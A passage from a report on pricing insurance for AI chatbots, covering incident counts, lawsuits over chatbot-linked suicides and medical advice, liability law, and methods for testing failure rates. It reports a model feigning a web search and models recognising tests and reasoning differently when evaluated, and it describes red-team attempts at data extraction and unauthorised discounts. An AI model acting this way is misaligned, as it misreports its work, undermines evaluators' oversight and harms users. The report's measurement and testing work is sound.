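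The counts were much less stable than the labels. The model found two full matches in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each describing one suicide, and 12 for 2025. Its estimate of the number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries described individual cases and three described safety tests. The other three were general stories, and two of them accounted for nearly all of the increase in estimated harms. One reported OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

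The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four people harmed. An underwriter counting harms of this kind in 2025 could therefore get 4 or 110,025, depending on the database and how it treats general stories.

Mengesha and colleagues use these figures as lower bounds and point out that they all rise, but this is weak evidence of a trend. Their own procedure is to draw no conclusion when either year has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024. Newspapers also paid more attention to chatbots and suicide in 2025, so reports could have risen even if harms had not.

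### Comparing incidents with usage

Trout and colleagues asked whether incidents are growing as fast as use. They built an index of incidents and an index of use, and set both to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's content-moderation figures, Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports, and lawsuits involving generative AI. The usage index averages the number of ChatGPT users, the number of Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on model access. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

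By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years. The researchers recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception omitted both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which had very little data for 2023.

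This check shows that no single series drives the result, but it doesn't help if the series measure the wrong thing. Moderation figures and account bans rise when a company gets better at catching misuse, and they include harm that the company prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' interest as well as on injuries, and the legal count includes copyright disputes. Newer "reasoning" models process far more text to answer one question, and Google now adds AI to ordinary searches. Both raise measured use, the other side of the ratio, without giving customers more chances to receive bad advice from a chatbot.

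One comparison avoids some of these problems because both of its figures come from OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. The ratio of actions and reports to messages therefore fell by only about 12%, whereas the combined index fell by an average of more than 50% a year. Better detection may be hiding a larger improvement at OpenAI, but the difference between the two declines is a good reason not to build an 80% decline into a price. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive".

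Even a real decline would not make chatbots cheaper to insure in total, because the incident index still nearly quadrupled. If claims had followed both indexes exactly, an insurer that charged per conversation could have cut its rate by 80% and still covered its claims, while one that charged each company a flat premium would have faced almost four times the claims for the same income.

### What prevalence figures measure

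Developers can see conversations that never make the news. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so those rates would mean about 1.3 million and 600,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement can change the estimates substantially.

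Newer figures are scarce. Mengesha and colleagues found that Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini as of May 2026, so they had to apply OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot. That assumption is questionable for companion apps. They cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% did so for emotional support. An app that attracts lonely teenagers probably has a much higher rate than a general assistant that people also use for routine work.

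OpenAI's rates describe users in distress but do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress or made it worse. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have had them for years, and the chatbot may have responded well. To measure harm, a researcher would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or who used a version that replied differently. A developer could attempt the second comparison whenever it changes its default model, but outsiders lack the data.

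The rates are still useful for measuring exposure, meaning how many conversations could end very badly if the chatbot gave the wrong reply. An underwriter also needs to know how often the chatbot gives the wrong reply. OpenAI also published scores for its models' replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues used these scores to estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave a desired reply about 40% of the time until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October.

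They combined these shares with estimates of use to produce figures for all American conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% |

By these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of bad replies rose by two-thirds. Both counts of bad replies are probably too high, because OpenAI scored its models on "challenging" conversations and the estimate applies those scores to ordinary ones. The trend is also less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers ran a simulation that allowed their estimates of bad replies to be wrong by a factor of two and their estimates of conversations by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 59% chance that the rate of bad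 replies fell while use grew and a 10% chance that the rate rose. The remaining 32% was too unclear to classify.

### From a conversation to a payment

An insurer pays for an undesired chatbot reply only if someone is injured, brings a claim, and wins or settles it. Pricing that risk requires an estimate of how often each step happens, and public sources supply very few of these rates.

| Step | Best public evidence for suicide and self-harm | Missing number |
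|---|---|---|
| Risky conversation | About 12 million in the US in 2025 | Conversations by product and age group |
| Harmful reply | About 4 million, from the same estimate | Failure rate in real conversations |
| Injury | A few documented cases | Injuries that would not have happened without the reply |
| Claim | Lawsuits and news reports | Share of injured people who claim |
| Payment | Very few public sums | Share of claims that succeed, and their average cost |

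A calculation with invented rates shows how much the gaps matter. If one in 40,000 of the 4 million harmful replies causes an injury, one injured person in ten brings a claim, and three claims in ten succeed, there will be 100 injuries, ten claims and three payments. At $5 million each, the payments come to $15 million a year. If all three rates are three times as high, the total is $405 million. If all three are a third as high, it is about $560,000. Underwriters have no public data that would rule out either total, and the range does not account for uncertainty about the $5 million figure.

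Testing a chatbot can reduce the uncertainty in the second row of the table. The third row is harder to estimate, because an insurer can't run an experiment that exposes people in crisis to bad replies. The fourth depends partly on whether people know they have a claim. A family may learn about a relative's conversations with a chatbot only if someone unlocks the relative's phone.

The last row depends on proof. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, propose scoring each use of AI from 0 to 3 on three questions: whether the company had set enforceable limits on the system, whether it could reconstruct what the system did, and whether it had insurance that matched the loss. They consider a loss ready for an insurer only when all three are in place and connected. A transcript of what the chatbot told a customer often won't be enough, because the insurer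 may also need the model version, the deployer's instructions and any documents the chatbot had looked up. Without those, the insurer can't tell whether an error came from the developer's update or from an outdated page on the deployer's website.

A company with poor records could therefore have fewer successful insurance claims without having a safer chatbot. It might still have to pay the injured person, because a user's screenshot can be enough to win a lawsuit. An insurer that compared companies by paid claims alone would reward poor record-keeping.

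### The lawsuits so far

Lawsuits are the most detailed public record of chatbot harm, but their number is uncertain. Trout and colleagues cite a count of about 800 AI suits by American consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024. They also filtered a George Washington University database for their own index and found 173 generative AI cases over three years. The two counts cover different kinds of cases, and neither shows how many involve harm from a chatbot's replies.

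OpenAI faces the largest known group of chatbot injury suits. California has coordinated many of them in one San Francisco proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that a single court can deal with the questions they share. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had already helped file a dozen complaints in California when it added four more on October 14, 2026.

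The allegations cover very different injuries:

- Tech Justice Law (2026) describes the death by suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In two further suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis. A mother whose suit appears in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* also blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.
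- A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
- Two suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says that bad advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.
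- James Gates says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (2026).

Google faces similar claims. Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, reports that the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina have sued the company after she spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI on a school laptop. Schools that hand out such laptops might face claims too, so an insurer of schools could carry this risk even if it has never insured an AI company.

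State governments have also sued. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a case against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

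These cases create a different kind of loss from the families' suits. A deception claim depends largely on what the company told the public, so a state may not have to prove that a particular reply caused a particular death. A state can also seek penalties, which are harder to insure. A promise such as "safe for all ages" can add to a deployer's liability even if its chatbot is no worse than anyone else's.

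### Demands, settlements and awards

A lawsuit can produce three very different figures: what the plaintiff demands, what the parties settle for and what a court awards. Mixing them would make an estimate of severity unreliable. A dash in this table marks a figure that is not public or does not yet exist.

| Dispute | Demanded | Settled | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (defamation) | $110 million | — | — |
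| Families v. Character.AI and Google (suicide and mental health) | — | Agreed in January 2026, sum undisclosed | — |
| Walters v. OpenAI (defamation) | — | — | Nothing |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | — | — | — |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (refund advice) | C$880 | — | C$812 |

Only the smallest dispute has public figures for both what the plaintiff sought and what the plaintiff got. An underwriter would put the cost of a chatbot claim at a few hundred dollars by averaging the awards, but at tens of millions by averaging the demands. Settlements would be the best guide, because most lawsuits end that way, but the parties usually keep the sum secret. CNN reported in January that Character.AI, a companion app company, and Google had agreed to settle several families' suits. Insurers could learn from the announcement that such claims can be worth paying, but not how much the companies had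 agreed to pay.

Without real figures, people borrow from other kinds of case. Trout and colleagues suggest that each wrongful-death suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and the victims young. They cite personal-injury law firms' web pages about wrongful death in general, including an online settlement calculator. Such firms have an interest in making claims look valuable, and none of the pages concerns chatbots. The reasoning also applies less well to small deployers, because a family can't collect $20 million from a company that has $2 million and a policy with a $1 million limit.

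An insurer can lose money on a lawsuit even when its customer wins. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warns users that it makes mistakes and partly because Walters had suffered no financial loss. OpenAI had still paid lawyers for almost two years, and an insurer would record a case like this as a loss if the deployer's policy covered defense costs.

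In the Munich case against Google, the court rejected a similar defence. A false accusation could therefore cost an insurer only legal fees in one country and a full award in another.

### How unsettled law widens the range

Most of the uncertainty about cost comes from legal questions that courts have not settled. One is whether a chatbot is a product. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless, but under strict product liability, it can be enough to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI and other companies argue that a chatbot's output is free speech and that product liability law doesn't apply to it.

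An early ruling went against that argument. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties then settled, so no appeal court has reviewed her reasoning. In November 2026, families suing OpenAI in San Francisco still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

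Causation is just as difficult. A person's decision usually comes between a chatbot's reply and an injury, and the companies deny direct responsibility for crimes that users commit. A plaintiff may have to prove several steps, as the Gates case shows. Prosecutors charged Gates's wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case the following April for lack of evidence. Gates must now persuade a civil court, which requires less proof, that she poisoned him and that ChatGPT's help made a difference. In the Habib case, the family's lawyers stress that the police found no family or emotional cause for the death, which removes some other explanations. The man with bipolar disorder had delusions that his illness could at least partly explain.

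The cost of an injury to a chatbot company can vary severalfold depending on how liability is divided. Suppose a court values an injury at $10 million and finds the company 20% responsible. In some places the company would pay $2 million. In others it could have to pay the full $10 million if the others at fault can't pay.

It is also unclear whether Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits over what their chatbots say. This US law shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply, such as a user's false review. It fits chatbots poorly because they write their own replies, but a company could argue that its chatbot only repeated what it found on someone else's page. That argument would be stronger for a search summary that quotes a website than for a companion app that reassures a user in its own words.

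These doubts about the law don't average out across lawsuits the way ordinary bad luck does. An insurer might cover 20 similar suits, each of which would cost it $10 million if the courts allow such claims. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, its expected cost is $100 million. But the actual cost will probably not be close to that, because one appeal ruling could reduce it to legal fees or raise it to $200 million. More lawsuits of the same kind would not make the total easier to predict.

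New legislation settles some of these questions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, including software and AI. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could help a user if a chatbot worsened their delusions. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, such as a missed refund. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. Defendants will probably argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, which would revive the American dispute about speech in a different form.

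California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion apps to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, such as an airline's. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If one missing safeguard injured 10,000 users, their claims would total at least $10 million, even if few of them could prove a loss above $1,000.

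From July 2027, the California law will also require companion apps to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. Insurers will then be able to compare apps without relying only on what developers choose to release. But the data will still be a count of people in distress, and an app that detects distress well will report more referrals than one that misses it.

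## Testing a chatbot to estimate how often it fails

Past incidents show how chatbots in general have caused harm, but an underwriter has to price the risk of one particular chatbot. Two shops can rent the same model, give it different instructions and refund pages, and have very different failure rates. Before any customer uses a chatbot, a tester can hold thousands of conversations with it and count the material failures, meaning replies bad enough to lead to a covered claim.

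### Benchmarks, performance evaluations and red teaming

Trout and colleagues sort tests by purpose. A benchmark puts the same standard questions to many models so that people can compare them. A performance evaluation measures how one system behaves under the conditions it will meet in use. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. An underwriter pricing cover for a retailer's shopping assistant could use all of them:

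| Test | Example | Pricing question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The same 1,000 factual questions for every model | Is this model more accurate than others? |
| Performance evaluation | Realistic conversations about this shop's orders and refunds | How often will this chatbot fail? |
| Red teaming | Attempts to extract another customer's address | How bad could a failure be? |

Benchmark scores help an underwriter sort insurance applications quickly. But the scores measure the model, not the chatbot a retailer built on it, so they can't show that the retailer's refund page is out of date.

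Red teaming helps underwriters estimate how severe a failure could be. If testers get the chatbot to reveal one customer's address, the underwriter can ask how many other addresses the chatbot can access. A failed attack shows what one team could not do in the time it had, so Trout and colleagues are only partly right to argue that a system that withstands sustained attack has a smaller worst case.

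A red team's success rate measures how often people who are trying to cause a failure succeed, so an insurer can't use it as a claim frequency. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Suppose testers make 500 attempts to get the retailer's chatbot to promise an unauthorised discount, and 100 succeed. If one real conversation in 50,000 includes such an attempt, and customers are as skilled as the testers, the chatbot will make about four such promises per million conversations. Few of those will lead to a claim, since someone who tricked a chatbot will struggle to show that they reasonably relied on its promise. The red team also hasn't measured how often the chatbot offers the discount to customers who never asked for one.

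OpenAI has evidence that deliberately difficult prompts are a poor guide to a chatbot's everyday behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) looked at kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common when the company released a new model. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while tests built from ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

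### From 3,000 conversations to a failure rate

Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 test conversations that resemble its real traffic and finds six material failures, such as wrong refund promises. The measured rate is 6 ÷ 3,000, or 0.2%, but another 3,000 conversations might have produced three failures or ten. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this chance variation, runs from about 0.07% to 0.44%, or between 700 and 4,400 failures per million conversations.

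An insurer that based its price on a 0.2% failure rate could therefore be charging less than half of what it needs. More tests would narrow the interval, to between 0.15% and 0.26% if the retailer found 60 failures in 30,000 conversations.

These intervals assume that the conversations are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 replies from each model by running 90 prompts 100 times each. That is a good way to learn how a model handles those 90 prompts, but it is much less informative about varied traffic than 9,000 different prompts would be, because one unusually troublesome prompt can account for most of the failures.

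Severe harms are harder to measure because a test may not produce any. Suppose none of the 3,000 conversations includes advice that could put a customer in hospital. If the true rate of such advice is p, the chance that n conversations contain none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%.

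| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures still possible in a million relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A test that finds no severe failures also can't distinguish a good risk from a bad one. The invented deployer in the first section had a claim in either one of every 100,000 conversations or one of every 20,000. If every severe failure led to a claim, a test of 3,000 conversations would find no severe failures 97% of the time at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

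### Matching the test to real traffic

Testers often spend more effort on risky topics than customers do, which makes the raw failure rate too high. They can correct for this by measuring each topic separately and weighting it by its share of real conversations:

Failure rate = sum over all topics of (share of real traffic × failure rate in the test)

Suppose the retailer had run 1,000 tests on each of three topics and again found six failures:

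| Topic | Share of real traffic | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| Refunds | 18% | 1 | 0.018% |
| Product safety | 2% | 5 | 0.010% |

The weighted rate is 0.028%, about a seventh of the raw 0.2%. But an insurer would be rash to cut the premium by that much, because the retailer tested its riskiest topic well but did not test order tracking enough, which makes up 80% of traffic. Order tracking had no failures in testing, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That would add 0.24 percentage points to the overall rate, more than eight times the current estimate.

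The same idea works for individual conversations, where statisticians call it importance sampling. If a conversation is a tenth as common in real traffic as in the test, a failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure:

Failure rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum of (probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the test) for each failed conversation

No weighting can correct for a topic the testers left out. A retailer is less likely to miss one if it starts from its own chat logs, as OpenAI does. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A second model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

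The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release, but one was much further off. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it usually did better where rates had changed substantially.

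The study left out traffic from business customers, including companies that rent OpenAI's models for their own chatbots. A retailer could still use the method on its own logs. A company launching its first chatbot has no logs, and public data is a weaker substitute. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat also consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it probably resembles the study's traffic more closely than it would resemble a retailer's.

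### Correcting for mistakes by the grader

People can read 3,000 conversations but not three million, so testers commonly use a language model as the grader. The grader misses some failures and flags some good replies as failures. When failures are rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the failures it catches.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot fails in 200 of 100,000 test conversations, or 0.2%. The grader catches 90% of the failures, which is 180. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,800 good conversations, which is 998. It therefore flags 1,178 conversations in total, or 1.178%, almost six times the true failure rate.

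A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, removes this bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate:

Corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (1.178% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which gives back 0.2%. The true-positive rate is the share of failures that the grader catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good replies that it flags. People have to label a sample of conversations by hand to find both rates.

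The correction is very sensitive to errors in that sample. If the false-positive rate were really 0.9%, the same 1,178 flags would imply a failure rate of 0.31%, and if it were 1.1%, they would imply 0.09%. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 38,000 good conversations with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough to make the interval less than ten percentage points wide. That precision may be enough for comparing exam scores, but it is far too coarse for estimating a failure rate of 0.2%.

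When failures are rare, it is often better to have people read every conversation the grader flags. In the example, they would read 1,178 conversations, confirm 180 failures and divide by 90% to allow for those the grader missed. False alarms then take time to read but don't distort the estimate. That time adds up in larger tests, since three million clean conversations would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

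Insurers should also be careful about using one grader's error rates for several applicants. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader was little better than chance on the first model's answers and clearly better on the second's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct the comparison between the two models, the result ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. An insurer that made the same mistake could give the discount to the riskier chatbot.

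The grader must also use the insurance policy's definition of a failure. A general safety grader might flag a rude reply that nobody could sue over and pass a polite one that misquotes the refund rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calculates a separate failure rate for each definition, because any change in the definition directly changes the expected number of incidents.

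### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

To avoid running three million tests for each policy, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic. It relies on a chatbot's ability to answer the same message differently each time. A prompt that gets a safe reply in one test may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one, and recording only that the reply was safe leaves out that probability.

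The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behavior.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to see how high the scores would go among many more prompts.

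Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Extending the line through those two points gives a chance of at least about 0.6% for one prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for one in 100,000. The tester can make this forecast without having seen a prompt that fails 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for dangerous instructions. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful reply. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. They also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment would be harmful, which is closer to what an insurer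 needs. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test prompts.

Those errors are too large for an insurer to set a premium. They also come from favorable conditions, because the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that the method assumes the line stays straight well beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. They tried the method on real user messages that WildChat had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

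A retailer could have the same problem after a product recall. Customers would suddenly ask whether an item in their home was dangerous, and a test from the month before might contain no such question. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. This worked well in a password-guarding game and a simple simulated maze, but a deployer that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way.

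Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead. They alter a model's internal workings to create a less safe version, collect its replies, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for the same accuracy. But the tester needs access to the model's internal parameters, which developers of closed models don't give insurers.

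Angell and colleagues also show that a single test prompt can give a misleading estimate. When they had another model reword harmful requests, without trying to trick the model being tested, the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from less than one in a million to 19%. These were fairly small models answering requests they should have refused, so a retailer's chatbot may be less sensitive to how customers word questions about refunds. Even so, a good test should ask the same question in many different ways.

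Later work has not removed these limits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of generating realistic examples of rare misbehavior. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. For now, an underwriter can use a rare-failure forecast to decide which chatbots need more testing, but shouldn't use it to set a price.

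### Long conversations and users in crisis

A customer asking a shop's chatbot about a parcel may need three replies, while someone using a companion app may receive hundreds. If each reply has a 0.01% chance of being a material failure, a conversation with 200 replies has about a 2% chance of containing one. An insurer that charged both businesses the same rate per conversation would undercharge the companion app, even if the two chatbots had the same failure rate per reply.

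The chance of a failure may also rise as a conversation continues. Trout and colleagues warn that a chatbot may refuse a harmful request at first but comply by the tenth message, and they recommend including long exchanges in both performance evaluations and red teaming. Williams and colleagues, however, found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Their result is weak evidence about companion apps because it concerns average rates across ordinary ChatGPT use, where most users are not developing a delusion.

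Replaying old logs is a limited test of a new chatbot because the user's messages were responses to the old one. If the old chatbot agreed with a user's delusion for a month, the log contains a month of increasingly deluded messages, and replaying it can't show how the user would have responded to a new chatbot that disagreed on the first day. Testers can have another model play the user, but the result then depends on how realistically that model imitates a person in distress.

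Conversations with people in crisis are also too rare to test by random sampling. If they make up one in 1,000 of a chatbot's conversations, a representative sample of 3,000 will include about three. The tester should therefore test them separately and weight the result by their share of all conversations. If a certain severe harm can arise only in these conversations, 3,000 crisis tests in which it doesn't occur bound its rate at 0.1% of crisis conversations, or one in a million conversations overall. Random sampling would need three million tests to reach the same bound. This shortcut depends entirely on the assumption that the harm can't arise in other conversations, and people in crisis don't always say that they are in crisis.

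Undesired replies to people in crisis are common enough to measure with a much smaller test. According to the estimates in the previous section, ChatGPT's default model gave a desired reply in about 92% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm from October 2025. If a tester found 24 undesired replies in 300 such conversations, the interval for the rate of undesired replies would run from about 5% to 12%. An underwriter could use such a test to compare two companion apps, but it would not show how many undesired replies lead to an injury.

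### Tuning to the test and noticing the test

A deployer that knows the test questions can fix those answers and little else, even without being dishonest. Suppose the retailer corrects the six failures from its first test, runs the same 3,000 conversations again and finds no failures. This shows only that it fixed six known problems, although by the rule of three its failure rate now appears to be below 0.1%. It needs new conversations to find out whether customers will meet other problems.

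Trout and colleagues suggest auditing a company in two rounds, with time in between to fix the problems found in the first. This is a sensible way to reduce losses. For pricing, the insurer should use questions in the second round that the company has never seen, and keep some of them secret for the next renewal.

Models can also recognise a test from its style. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own earlier work came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

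A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so Williams and colleagues also looked at the model's written reasoning. In tests designed to catch misconduct, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. This reasoning was also more likely to affect its decisions in those tests than in replayed conversations. If a model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, the measured failure rate will be too low, and so will a premium based on it.

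Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem. On all three of the study's measures, signs of test awareness in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. A retailer's testers can get some of this benefit by copying how customers write, including typing errors, missing order numbers and two questions in one message.

### When results expire

Most policies last a year, and a chatbot can change many times in that period. By the previous section's estimates, ChatGPT's share of desired replies to users in crisis doubled between July and August 2025. An insurer relying on the July result would have been overestimating the risk within weeks. If an update had made the replies worse, the insurer would have underestimated the risk.

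The developer's model is only one of the parts that can change. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, lists changes that should prompt a new assessment: a new model version, new instructions, different source documents, access to new tools and a different group of customers. If Air Canada had rewritten the bereavement page that its chatbot linked to, an earlier test of the chatbot's answers about refunds would have gone out of date even if the chatbot had stayed the same.

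AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts when a company can show that the rest is unchanged. This would save the retailer from repeating 3,000 conversations each time it edits a page. But showing that the rest is unchanged may be hard with a language model, because a new instruction about refunds can also change how the chatbot answers questions about safety.

Failure rates drift even between releases. For the typical kind of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues found more variation during the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next. OpenAI adjusted the product's instructions during those periods, so the model may not be the only cause of the drift. Whatever the cause, regular retests are worthwhile for an insurer even if the deployer reports no change.

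A retest has to be large enough to detect an increase in the failure rate that would matter to the insurer. If the retailer repeats its 3,000-conversation test every quarter and the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, it should see about 30 failures instead of six, which is a clear increase. If the rate rises to 0.3%, it should see about nine. The insurer couldn't distinguish that from chance, although its expected claims would have risen by half.

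### What an AIUC-1 certificate shows

AIUC-1 is the best-known attempt to turn such tests into something an insurer can use. AIUC launched it in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents, including chatbots that can issue refunds or change bookings. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 required safeguards (controls) in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor examines the company once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

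Trout and colleagues, three of whom disclose that they work for AIUC, report that AIUC-1 requires specific protections against hallucination, such as filters that check a reply against source documents. Companies also have to reach set scores in performance evaluations. ISO 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucination and sets no scores. AIUC-1 also includes tests of whether an agent will take actions outside its authority, such as issuing an unauthorised refund. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which suits a technology that changes this quickly.

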